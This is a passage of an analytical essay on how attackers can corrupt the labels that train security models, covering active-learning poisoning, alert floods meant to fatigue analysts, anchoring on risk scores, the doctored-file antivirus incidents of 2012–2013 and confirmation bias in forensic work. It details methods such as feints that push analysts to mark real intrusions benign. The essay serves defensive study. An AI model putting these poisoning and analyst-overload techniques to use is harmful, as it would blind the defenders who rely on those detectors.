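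In that CIFAR-10 test, only 0.5% of the pool was poisoned, but poisoned images made up about 4.5% of the images labelled under entropy sampling. The learner requested labels for a tenth of the pool, including 89.4% of the poisoned images. Random selection picked 8.6% of the poisoned images, which made up about 0.4% of the labelled images, and the attack's success rate was 16%. Entropy sampling therefore gave the attacker about ten times as large a share of the new training data as random selection did. Margin sampling was harder to exploit than entropy sampling. It picked about a third of the poisoned images, and the attack succeeded 30% of the time.

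These results depended on access to the defender's model. When Zhi and colleagues prepared their images with one model and used them against another, the attack did no better than under random selection. Two models with similar accuracy can be uncertain about different items. Double-Cross did not require access to the model's internals, but it allowed up to 520,000 test queries. An outsider would probably struggle to send that many queries to a SOC's internal triage model unnoticed, though a public scanning service might answer them.

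None of these studies attacked a security model, and adapting attacks from images to files would be hard. An image can absorb a little noise without looking different, but malware has to keep running after every change. Even so, *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* warns that correctly labelled apps could slowly shift a detector's boundary until other malware gets through, and it calls defending active learning an open problem. By contrast, *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) cites earlier work in which active learning helped to limit poisoning of malware classifiers, but its own tests covered noisy labels, not deliberate attacks.

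Discarding strange-looking items before review, though an obvious defence, works against the purpose of active learning. New malware families also look strange, and the team has analysts review items in order to find them.

### When real attacks are rare

An attacker who cannot influence a query strategy may still benefit from the mix of items in the queue, because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested it on email security.

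Participants in the study did simulated clerical work with messages that contained sensitive personal information. Each handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% (3, 15 or 60 messages) were attacks. The researchers played the adversary and controlled how often attacks arrived. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and as attacks became rarer, accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate. On such a curve, halving the rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers accuracy as much as halving it from 20% to 10%.

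The experiment had only 33 participants, all students, according to a blog post by the security company Kaspersky. If the three groups were equal in size, the 1% condition contained 33 attacks in total. The students were not security analysts, and they were doing office work when the attacks arrived. The direction of the result fits a well-established effect, but the experiment gives little idea of how many more alerts a trained analyst would miss.

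Part of the effect may be sound reasoning rather than bias. If an email has features that are ten times as common in attacks as in ordinary messages, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that it is an attack by ten. In an inbox where 20% of messages are attacks, the odds rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of 71%. Where 1% are attacks, they rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of only 9%. A sensible reader would therefore report the email in the first inbox and let it through in the second. Sawyer and Hancock describe the prevalence effect as a loss of detection beyond what such reasoning would justify, but an attacker gains from both that loss and the reasonable decision to let more emails through.

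Attackers need to do little to keep their attacks rare, because good defences already make them rare. As automatic filters remove more attacks, the people who check what is left become less likely to notice the attacks that get through, which Sawyer and Hancock call the prevalence paradox. They also discuss someone deliberately creating this condition to weaken an opponent's staff.

Automation can make threats rarer or more common among the items analysts review, depending on what it removes. An email filter makes attacks rarer by deleting them, while a triage model that closes false alarms makes real ones more common among the alerts that remain. The model at Sophos removed 61% of alerts but very few that deserved an investigation, so the share worth investigating rose to about two and a half times what it had been. Threats are also common in queues produced by uncertainty sampling. If the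 model's probabilities are accurate, about half of the items it scores near 0.5 are malicious. Rarity should therefore matter more for triage and for emails that users report than for files that an active-learning system selects.

A closer test of security work would vary how often alerts are real. *Cry Wolf* (2020) describes a platform for such experiments and one study that used it, in which 51 people classified 50 alerts about suspicious logins as true or false alarms, with no time limit. Half the alerts were false for 25 of the participants, and 86% were false for the other 26. Even the second group saw one real alert in every seven, and real queues can have far fewer. At the financial company where analysts tried active learning, only 4% of the emails that a vendor's model flagged were real threats. Planting known test attacks in a queue would raise the share of attacks, so it is a possible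 remedy.

### When there are too many alerts

Most alerts are false even when the detector is good, because harmless events vastly outnumber attacks. On a network that records a million events a day, 50 of them malicious, a detector that catches all 50 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces about 1,050 alerts. More than 95% of those alerts are false. People who overlook this and judge an alarm only by the detector's accuracy commit the base-rate fallacy.

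*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) uses a rate of 12 alerts per analyst per hour, or five minutes each. At that rate, the 1,050 alerts would occupy 11 analysts for an eight-hour shift. If an attacker triggers another 1,000, the same analysts must either cut their time to just over two and a half minutes per alert or leave about half the alerts unopened. The paper also calculates that checking every false alarm from packet-level detection at 2011 traffic volumes would take more than 37,000 analysts per shift. No team has that many, so analysts always leave some alerts unreviewed, and an attacker who triggers more alerts increases the number they skip.

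The effect of this load on analysts is usually called alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines it as the point at which one or more measurable quantities, such as the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, exceed what the site can tolerate. Fatigue defined this way is easy to measure because the definition describes the queue more than the analyst. However, it does not cover an analyst who closes every alert on time without really reading any of them.

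Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, modelled an attacker who deliberately overloads analysts with feints, which are low-effort actions that set off alerts and draw attention away from a real attack. The name comes from denial-of-service attacks, which exhaust a computer with useless requests.

In one model, feints and real attacks arrive at random times, and the analyst cannot tell from an alert which of the two caused it. The analyst needs a minimum time *T* to reach a correct verdict but switches to the next alert as soon as it appears. If alerts arrive at an average rate *β*, the analyst gets enough time with probability e^(−*βT*), so doubling the rate squares this probability. For an analyst who needs one minute per alert, an increase from an average of one alert a minute to two lowers the probability from 37% to 14%.

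Huang and Zhu propose making most alerts less noticeable, so that the operator inspects only every *m*-th one and is not interrupted in between. The chance of having enough time is then e^(−*βT*) × Σ (*βT*)^*n*/*n*!, for *n* from 0 to *m* − 1. The table applies this formula to the same operator and assumes that every verdict is correct once a full minute has passed.

| The operator inspects | Correct verdicts per 100 alerts, at one alert a minute | Correct verdicts per 100 alerts, at two alerts a minute |
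|---|---|---|
| Every alert | 37 | 14 |
| Every second alert | 37 | 20 |
| Every third alert | 31 | 23 |
| Every fourth alert | 25 | 21 |

Under the heavier load, the operator gets more verdicts right by ignoring two alerts out of three. Huang and Zhu found the same pattern when they added penalties for wrong and missing verdicts. Risk is lowest when the operator deliberately ignores a moderate share of alerts, provided the penalty for a missing verdict is about equal to the reward for a correct one. If that penalty is very large, risk is lower when the operator looks briefly at every alert.

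These results come from calculation and simulation, without human operators. The finding that more alerts lead to more errors follows directly from the assumption that accuracy rises with inspection time. This assumption is plausible, but the model provides no evidence for it.

A second model, in *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021), adds the operator's stress, which rises with each alert that arrives during an inspection. In line with the Yerkes–Dodson law from psychology, a little stress improves efficiency but a lot reduces it. A learning algorithm adjusts how many of the following alerts to make less noticeable, based on which inspections the simulated operator completes. Compared with leaving all alerts equally prominent, this cut the expected cost of an attack by up to 20%, from $1,527 to $1,221.

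The dollar figures come from assumed salaries and losses, and other settings come from earlier publications. Alerts in the simulation arrive 6 to 15 seconds apart on average, and a real attack takes 15 to 20 seconds to inspect. These times fit an operator watching a control-room screen better than an analyst who spends five minutes on an alert. In the model, every feint also uses some of the attacker's resources, and a faster flood uses more.

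### How a skipped alert becomes a benign label

An alert that an analyst misses during a flood does not by itself corrupt a model. Huang and Zhu's simulated operators mark an alert as undecided if they don't inspect it or don't finish inspecting it, and in *RADAMS* the system queues it for later. If a retraining system leaves such alerts out of the training data, the attacker may hide an intrusion but adds no false labels to that data.

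Many systems have no such third option. A detector trained to separate malicious from benign needs one of those two labels for each example, so someone has to decide what to do with the examples that nobody judged. Labeling them benign is tempting because nearly all of them are. Sophos does this with alerts that analysts leave out of an investigation, and Brad Miller's malware detector did it with most of the files that nobody reviewed.

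A hurried dismissal gives the same result more directly, because the analyst closes the alert as a false alarm and it enters the training data explicitly labeled "benign". Unless the system stores how long the analyst looked, a verdict after five seconds counts as much as one after twenty minutes. An analyst who faces 400 similar alerts may open ten, find nothing, and close all 400 together. If four of the unopened alerts were real, that single decision adds four wrong labels to the training data.

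The attacker's gain depends on how closely the feints resemble the real attack. Unrelated feints cause mistakes across the whole queue. If the feints resemble the attacker's intrusion, analysts learn to dismiss that kind of alert, so they mislabel the alerts that matter to the attacker.

Such feints can also influence a model through labels that are arguably correct. A failed login that did no damage is reasonable to close, even if an attacker caused it. A triage model like the one at Sophos uses the share of each kind of alert that analysts recently sent for investigation. If analysts normally send 10 of the 50 weekly alerts of one kind for investigation, the share is 20%. If an attacker adds 450 feints of that kind in a week and analysts reasonably dismiss them all, the share falls to 2%. The next real alert of that kind would then probably get a lower score. Nobody has published a test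 of this, and the model's other features might compensate.

Analysts who are tired of a noisy alert can also change the detection rule to exclude the cases that bother them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exclusions accumulate and persist in repositories of detection rules. An exclusion added during a flood of alerts may therefore remain long after the flood ends. The events it covers no longer raise that alert, so analysts give no verdicts on them and can't correct the model.

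## Anchoring on earlier verdicts and scores

Before an analyst opens an item, some person or program has usually judged it. The alert has a risk score, VirusTotal shows how many antivirus products detect the file, and a colleague on the last shift may have left a note. Any of these can anchor the analyst's judgement, so an attacker who lowers a malware sample's score, or gets a few products to flag a harmless program, may also shift the analyst's label.

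### Measuring the pull

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Rewards for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

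*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) points out that the starting value can also be a person's own partial calculation. In another of the 1974 experiments, school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who read 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who read the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. An analyst who forms an impression from the first few lines of a log could anchor on it in the same way, even without seeing a score.

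Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, proposed a way to put a number on the effect. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs their experiment, describes a first group of 53 students who estimated 15 uncertain quantities without help. Another 103 students first saw an anchor, either low (the 15th percentile of the first group's estimates) or high (the 85th). The anchoring index compares the answers that follow each anchor:

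index = (typical answer after the high anchor − typical answer after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the answers were as far apart as the anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman used medians as the typical answers, though means also work. Their average index was 0.49, according to *Fooling with facts* (2019). For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36.

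In an invented security example, two groups of analysts rate the same file from 0 (harmless) to 100 (malicious). One group sees a risk score of 80 and rates the file 62 on average. The other sees a score of 20 and rates it 38 on average. The anchoring index is (62 − 38) / (80 − 20) = 0.4.

The effect on the labels depends on the rating above which analysts call a file malicious. Suppose that threshold is 50, the file is malware, and analysts' ratings follow a bell curve around each group's average with a standard deviation of 15. About 21% of the analysts who see a score of 80 will wrongly call the file benign, compared with 79% of those who see a score of 20. If analysts judge ten similar files separately, a 79% error rate means that most of the files will be mislabeled 96% of the time. If an attacker can only lower the score from 80 to 60, the error rate rises to 39%, and the chance that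 most of the files will be mislabeled is about 16%.

However, an anchor that shifts ratings does not always change decisions. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, found that the anchors had large effects on doctors' estimates of risk but did not change which treatment they chose. Holding the doctors accountable did not reduce the anchoring. An analyst's label is more like a choice of treatment than an estimate of risk, so an index based on ratings may overstate the damage to the training data.

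Psychologists have proposed more than one mechanism for anchoring. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) describes one account in which people start from the anchor and adjust step by step but stop too soon. In another, the anchor makes nearby numbers come to mind more easily. The effect is also fairly specific. An anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate influenced estimates of its width much less than estimates of its height. A risk score may therefore affect an analyst's answer to "how risky is this?" more than the answer to "which program opened this connection?"

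### When following a score is reasonable

A risk score usually contains information about the file, so an analyst who ignored it would make more mistakes. This differs from the wheel of fortune, whose number contains no information about Africa, so any pull towards it is a bias. In *Fooling with facts*, 549 people predicted future events after seeing numbers that often described past outcomes. The average anchoring index was 0.61, a high value that the paper attributes partly to the numbers' apparent relevance.

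How much weight a score deserves depends on its accuracy. If the analyst's unaided estimate and the score are both right on average, and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the score a weight of

*w* = *a*² / (*a*² + *s*²)

where *a* is the typical size (standard deviation) of the analyst's errors and *s* that of the score's errors. If the two are equally accurate, the score deserves a weight of 0.5. If its errors are twice as large as the analyst's, it deserves 0.2. For analysts who take a weighted average of the two, the weight on the score equals the anchoring index. The index of 0.4 in the invented example would therefore be too high for the poor score and too low for the good one, and nobody could tell which from the index alone.

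The formula stops working if the score's errors and the analyst's are related. A score that relies on a file's digital signature adds little for an analyst who is looking at the same signature. The formula also stops working if the attacker has adjusted the file until its score fell, because the score's accuracy on ordinary files is then a poor guide to its accuracy on this one. Antivirus products often recognise malware late, so zero detections are much weaker evidence that a file is safe if it appeared this morning than if it has been around for a year.

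### Pathologists with an AI's estimate

The most detailed recent measurement in trained experts comes from medicine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other member of laboratory staff, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. Participants estimated what percentage of the cells in tissue images were tumour cells, which laboratories need to know before they run some genetic tests. Pathologists estimate this by eye because counting the cells takes too long for routine work, and their estimates often differ widely.

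Each participant judged 20 images without help. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again, this time with a prediction from an AI system. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI was a working cell detector that nobody had tampered with. Its predictions were very accurate on about half the images and wrong in either direction on the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each final answer from the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's prediction. The earlier estimate got a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. If an expert had given two images the same unaided estimate but the AI's prediction was 10 points higher for one of them, the final answer for that image was about 4.4 points higher. These weights measure something similar to Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchoring index, but that index requires high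 and low anchors for the same item.

The 0.44 weight probably overstates the AI's influence. Experts who ignored the AI would still give slightly different answers the second time, and those answers would tend to agree with the AI because both follow the true percentage. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without the AI, so it can't show how much of the weight arises this way. A further analysis partly addresses this problem. Experts' answers still moved toward the AI's prediction, though less strongly, when that prediction was less accurate than their own.

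| | No time limit | Ten seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without the AI, in percentage points | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with the AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Weight on the expert's own earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's prediction | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Correct verdicts that became wrong with the AI | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.42 | 27.79 |

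The verdicts in the table concern the threshold of 25% tumour cells that one kind of DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of 560 answers (7%), an expert switched from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side, matching the AI's answer. Rosbach and colleagues count these switches as automation bias. The 560 answers include those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must have been higher among answers where such a switch was possible.

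In another 29 answers, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. Although the experts' estimates became more accurate on average, their switches to the AI's side of the threshold did slightly more harm than good. Security labels also depend on a threshold, so a team that checks only whether a score improves its analysts' ratings could miss a problem with their labels. The numbers are small, though, and some experts whose estimates were near 25% might have changed sides on a second look without the AI.

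Time pressure increased the weight on the AI's prediction from 0.41 to 0.48 but did not change the number of correct verdicts that experts reversed. An attacker who floods analysts with alerts might similarly make them rely more on the scores, though only slightly, judging by these figures.

More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Participants placed themselves in one of four experience bands, from under five years to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 with each step up. Only two participants were in the lowest band, so the study provides little evidence about novices, who do much of the triage in many SOCs. Confidence was a poor safeguard, because participants felt more confident in their answers with the AI than without it and relied on it more when they felt more confident.

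### When the label itself is a suggestion

Many companies that produce training data have a model suggest a label and a person confirm or correct it. In Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara's *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowd workers assigned themes such as vaccine hesitancy to quotations from community discussions. Some worked alone, and others saw a language model's labels, either as text or already highlighted. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

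The workers who saw suggestions adopted many of them, which significantly changed the mix of labels. These workers felt more confident but were no faster. Because the themes were a matter of interpretation, Schroeder and colleagues could show that the labels had shifted but not that they had become wrong.

The majority vote did not cancel the shift, because all five people saw the same suggestion. When the researchers then graded the language model against these labels, its measured performance rose. The same would happen in a SOC that tests a model against its analysts' verdicts, unless the system hides the model's score until the analyst has judged.

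A suggestion can influence people even when they do not accept it. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports a video-labelling experiment in which annotators left only 24.2% of the suggested segments unchanged. They moved the boundaries of 64.7% and relabelled 50.1%, but never deleted a segment. According to the paper, such edits may still follow the structure the model proposed. Similarly, an analyst who lowers an incident's severity from high to medium may never ask whether the alerts grouped under it belong together.

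The strength of anchoring also depends on the material being labeled. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compares labels for objects in photographs, collected with and without a proposed class. The proposals clearly influenced the labels in one general collection and for kitchen objects in another, but had little or no effect in KITTI, a collection of driving scenes. The paper links the difference to how ambiguous the objects look and how distinct the classes are. This supports the idea that misleading cues work best on the ambiguous items that uncertainty sampling picks.

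Correcting a suggestion often takes more work than accepting it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online participants check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. The researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. A triage tool that asks for a written reason only when the analyst disagrees with the score also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing.

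Beck and colleagues also tested whether first impressions last by making the first three of ten suggestions either all correct or all wrong, and found no effect on later answers. This is mild evidence that an intruder would gain little by first letting the analyst come to trust a score, though three suggestions in one sitting differ greatly from months of work with the same tool. Participants' attitudes towards AI predicted their performance better than anything else, and sceptics caught more errors.

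None of these experiments tested security analysts or had an adversary choose the suggestion. They make it likely that scores and earlier verdicts influence analysts too, but they do not provide an anchoring index for a SOC. Researchers could measure one by adapting Jacowitz and Kahneman's design. One group of analysts would judge real cases without a score, other groups would judge the same cases with a high or a low score, and everyone would give both a label and a rating.

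### Copied antivirus verdicts

Antivirus companies have long been able to see one another's verdicts, so their industry offers field evidence. *On the way to better testing*, a 2010 post on the antivirus company Kaspersky's research blog, Securelist, reports that a German computer magazine created a harmless file and asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it. The magazine then uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 products detected it.

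Kaspersky repeated the test with 20 harmless files and added false detections for ten of them. Ten days after it began uploading the files to VirusTotal, up to 14 other companies' products detected those ten. Kaspersky acknowledged that aggressive heuristics, general rules for spotting suspicious traits, had probably caused some of the detections. The post does not include results for the other ten files, which could have shown how many detections the heuristics caused.

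The antivirus company ESET, whose product had flagged none of the files, thought the result looked worse than it was. ESET wrote in *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files, and that at least one had called them suspicious rather than malicious. It also passed on a report that at least two products had later flagged a trivial program built with the same compiler and settings, and asked whether a rule derived from Kaspersky's false detections was responsible. If so, the copied error had spread to similar files, much as a wrong label does in a retrained model. Kaspersky and ESET soon agreed in a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that false detections can pass from one vendor to the next and that VirusTotal is not a tool for validating samples.

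An accident in the same year gave clearer evidence of copying. Panda Security, a Spanish antivirus company, published a harmless program that let customers check their connection to its servers, and deliberately had its own product flag it. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* reports that Kaspersky then wrongly identified the program as Bredolab, a malware family that opens a back door into a computer. Over the next eight weeks, 14 other products on Panda's list adopted some version of that name. Two products could independently find a harmless file suspicious, but they are unlikely to independently mistake it for the same unrelated malware family. Some products may have shared the name without deliberate copying, because vendors license one another's detection engines.

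When products copy each other's verdicts, counting detections overstates the evidence that a file is malicious. Suppose that 1% of incoming files are malicious and that a product is 20 times as likely to flag a malicious file as a harmless one. A single detection raises the probability that a file is malicious to 17%, and three independent detections raise it to 99%. If the second and third products copied the first, the probability stays at 17%. An analyst who feels nearly certain after seeing those three detections has reasoned correctly from the false belief that the products reached their verdicts independently.

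Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran a similar test but did not falsely flag the files itself. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and said they were clean. Seven products flagged them, and a week later half of the products did. The modifications might explain the first seven detections, but the later increase suggests copying. The only evidence for this increase is Sharov's recollection several years after the test.

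### The doctored files of 2012 and 2013

The companies had used harmless, unimportant files in those tests. Someone then began to alter widely used files. In November 2012, Kaspersky's products flagged legitimate software from the Steam gaming platform, the Russian internet company Mail.ru and the Chinese messaging service QQ. Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, wrote in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (2015) that an unknown party had spent several months supplying copies of these programs with malicious code added. Kaspersky's system stored the copies as malicious. When the real developers released updates, the system found them similar to the stored copies and flagged them too.

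Microsoft had the same problem on 7 March 2013, when its antivirus product flagged a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013), Microsoft's own account, reports that the error affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that the company corrected it within eight hours. The day before the error, Microsoft's systems had received hundreds of clean files altered to contain fragments of antivirus companies' detection patterns.

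The attack went on for months. In their slides *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (2013), Batchelder and Jia counted about 300 altered clean files and some 2,000 junk files that no one had seen in ordinary use. Many vendors passed the files on to others and added detections for them. Two of the files reached the collection that AV-Test, an independent laboratory, used to grade antivirus products, so a product could have lost marks for correctly ignoring them.

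### The allegations against Kaspersky

Several companies reported attacks of this kind but did not identify the attacker. In August 2015, Reuters published allegations by two anonymous former Kaspersky employees that the company had spent more than ten years secretly tricking rivals into flagging clean files. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets and said that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against companies he thought were copying his company's work. They declined to describe any specific attack in detail. Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident.

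Kaspersky (2015) denied ever running such a campaign and called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It described the 2010 test as a one-time experiment that it had made public, and pointed out that it had been a victim itself in 2012. Two weeks later, Reuters described emails from 2009 in which Eugene Kaspersky appeared to favour using false positives against AVG (*Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows*, The Moscow Times). The emails do not confirm that an attack on AVG took place, and Kaspersky replied that they "may not be legitimate". Sharov, who had no commercial reason to defend a competitor, said he was not sure that Kaspersky would have attacked other companies deliberately.

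The published tests and the companies' reports show that false verdicts spread between vendors and that someone exploited this with doctored files. Kaspersky's responsibility for any of the attacks remains an allegation.

### Anchored people or copying machines?

Most of the copying seems to have been automatic. Jia and Batchelder blame Microsoft's automated systems for the false detections, and Eugene Kaspersky wrote that the attackers had put malicious code exactly where automatic systems would look for it. Panda Security also blamed automation for the spread of the Bredolab name, since vendors faced tens of thousands of new malware variants a day. None of these accounts describes an analyst who examined a doctored file and misjudged it. The companies' explanation is plausible given how many files were arriving, though they may have found it less embarrassing to blame a machine than their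 staff.

People decided how much weight the automated systems should give other companies' verdicts, but that decision may not have been anchoring either. Securelist explained that many product tests used huge collections of files that nobody had checked individually, and treated a file as malicious if enough products detected it. A vendor that did not follow the others scored lower, so copying their verdicts was a sensible way to do well in such tests, even if it was bad for customers.

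An analyst who did open a file could still have anchored on earlier verdicts. The same post says that if ten vendors call a file a Trojan downloader, "this helps you know where to start". An analyst who starts there may give the ten verdicts too much weight, especially if nine of them are copies. The companies did not publish which files a person had reviewed or what that person had seen first, so we cannot tell from the incidents how often this happened.

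The incidents made products flag clean software, but a SOC would worry most about malware passing as harmless, which is what an intruder usually wants. The false verdicts also went into databases of known malware, not the training data of a statistical model, although today's malware detectors get most of their labels from these same vendors. By 2015, according to Reuters, security companies had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict without checking it, and Microsoft had stopped its automated rules from counting other vendors' detections when assessing a file.

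## Confirmation bias in investigations

An analyst who disregards a file's score still has to decide which logs to open, what the entries mean and when to stop looking. Confirmation bias can skew each decision towards what the analyst already believes about the case, even if that is only an assumption that the backup has set off another alert.

### Seeking, weighing and stopping

Someone who thinks a night-time data transfer was a backup will probably look for the backup's log entry before checking who else was logged in. Similarly, police with a suspect tend to look for more evidence against that person and ignore evidence that points elsewhere, according to *Justice at Risk?*, a study of legal decision-making. The study also cites research on crime scene investigators, who made different judgements about securing traces depending on whether they had heard that a death was a suicide or a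 violent one. If investigators never collect a trace, nobody can use it later to correct their mistake.

A belief can also change how an analyst interprets evidence. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), which concerns how people interpret the output of some machine-learning models, cites research in which people took even neutral or unfavourable evidence as support for their beliefs. For example, an analyst who believes a data transfer is a backup may take its encryption as confirmation, even though a careful thief would also encrypt the data.

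Analysts can also stop looking because they think the matter is settled. *Overcoming biases in cyber security problem analysis and decision making*, a trade article in Cybersecurity Magazine, illustrates this behavior but does not measure it.

Looking for confirmation can be reasonable. Checking the backup log takes a minute, and if no backup ran that night, the analyst can drop the backup explanation. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* calls this habit the positive test strategy and distinguishes it from confirmation bias. People use the strategy to test an idea they are still considering, whereas confirmation bias leads them to protect a belief they already hold. The check does harm when the analyst treats a positive result as proof even though it is weak evidence.

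Confirmation bias mostly affects how an analyst investigates, so it should show in which logs they open and skip. Anchoring on a risk score of 20 can lower an analyst's rating even if they have no belief about the case and every relevant log is on the screen. A low score can trigger both biases, which makes them hard to separate in practice.

### A clue that should change nothing

Suppose that nine in ten alerts about large night-time transfers have turned out to be backups, and the tenth was an intruder copying data. An analyst who starts out 90% sure that the next one is a backup is using past experience sensibly. Bayes' rule gives the effect of each new clue:

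odds after the clue = odds before it × P(clue | backup) / P(clue | intruder)

If 95% of backups and 95% of thefts are encrypted, the likelihood ratio is 1, so seeing encryption leaves the odds at 9:1, even though it fits the backup explanation well.

Suppose the analyst finds three clues of this kind and treats each as twice as likely under the backup story. The odds in favor of a backup rise from 9:1 to 72:1, even though the clues don't favor either explanation. The analyst then learns that the data went to an address the backup had never used, which is true of 2% of backups and 60% of thefts. This clue should divide the odds by 30.

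| Probability that the transfer is a backup | Analyst who weighs every clue correctly | Analyst who favours the backup story |
|---|---|---|
| Before any clues | 90% | 90% |
| After three neutral clues | 90% | 98.6% |
| After the unfamiliar address | 23% | 71% |

The second analyst weighed the address correctly and still concluded that the transfer was a backup. An analyst who closed the alert before checking the address would have been 90% sure it was a backup, and closing alerts at that point might be a sensible policy when the queue is long. Stopping early is therefore not proof of bias, but it helps an intruder whether or not the analyst is biased.

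Forensic scientists are stricter about prior beliefs. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* explains that information is relevant to an examiner's task only if it changes the probability of the evidence under one of the hypotheses. Knowing that a fingerprint came from a curved surface is relevant, because the curve can distort the print. A confession is not, because it doesn't change how well two prints match, and a court can consider it separately. By contrast, a SOC analyst has to give a final verdict, so the analyst should take past experience into account, but only once. A triage model may count that experience again if it learns from the verdict and also uses analysts' recent decisions as a feature, as the model at Sophos does.

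### One evidence file, four background stories

For their 2021 paper, *A Hierarchy of Expert Performance (HEP) Applied to Digital Forensics*, Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror tested how background stories affected 53 digital forensic examiners, who analyse data from computers and other devices as evidence. The examiners came from eight countries and worked alone, as Bastian reports in *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability*. Most were from Norway, and they had four to five hours to analyse a 3GB file and write a report, according to The Justice Gap's *Digital forensic evidence relied upon in court*.

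All the examiners received the same file, which resembled the contents of an ordinary work computer, and the same scenario, a leak of confidential information. Only the background story differed. According to Scottish Legal News' *Study reveals worrying biases of forensics experts*, some examiners heard that the suspect had confessed, and others that the police thought someone had framed her. A third group heard that she had sided with the workers in a wage dispute, an ambiguous hint at a motive. The control group heard no story.

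Sunde and Dror then checked which of 11 chosen traces, such as emails, documents and chats, each examiner had reported. None of the traces was complex, but nobody found all 11. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that 66% of the examiners found five to eight, 26% found four or fewer, and 8% found nine or ten. The article ranks the groups but doesn't give their averages.

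| Background story | Traces found |
|---|---|
| Someone may have framed the suspect | Fewest |
| None | More than with the framing story |
| The suspect confessed | About as many as with no story |
| The suspect took sides in a wage dispute | Most |

The wage-dispute group found significantly more traces. Forensic Magazine reports no other difference as significant and does not name the comparison group. The framing story would interest an intruder more, because an innocent explanation could lead investigators to find less. The order of the groups is consistent with that effect, but the significant result for the wage-dispute group does not show that examiners given the framing story found fewer traces than those given no story.

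The confession made surprisingly little difference. Perhaps examiners who thought the case was solved saw less reason to keep looking, while an ambiguous motive gave them a question to resolve. The experiment was not designed to test that explanation.

Examiners who had heard the same story often disagreed with one another. Sunde and Dror measured agreement with a coefficient on which 0.80 or more is strong and anything below 0.667 is inadequate. Agreement was highest on which traces the examiners had observed, but reached only 0.51 in the confession group and 0.44 in the framing group. Agreement on what the traces meant and on the conclusions was also low. A story may therefore shift a group's average while leaving each examiner hard to predict. This unpredictability is a bigger problem for an attacker who needs one particular verdict than for one who can try many times.

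The sample was small: Sunde said in a Forensic Focus interview, *Researcher Nina Sunde on Reducing Bias in Digital Forensic Analysis*, that 65 examiners agreed to take part and 53 finished, so four equal groups would have had about 13 people each. Many participants said they tested hypotheses to stay objective, but most did so only in their heads, which Sunde thinks probably does not work.

The researchers assigned the stories to compare the groups, and no opponent chose them to hide something. The examiners also had hours for one case, whereas an analyst triaging alerts may have minutes. The experiment counted the traces the examiners found, not verdicts of malicious or benign.

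Research on fingerprints comes closer to showing that background information about a suspect can change an examiner's judgement. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early study in which examiners judged prints they had judged before, now believing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. They changed 17% of their earlier judgements, though some might have changed on a second look anyway. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, showing an influence of confirmation bias.

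### What SOC analysts look for

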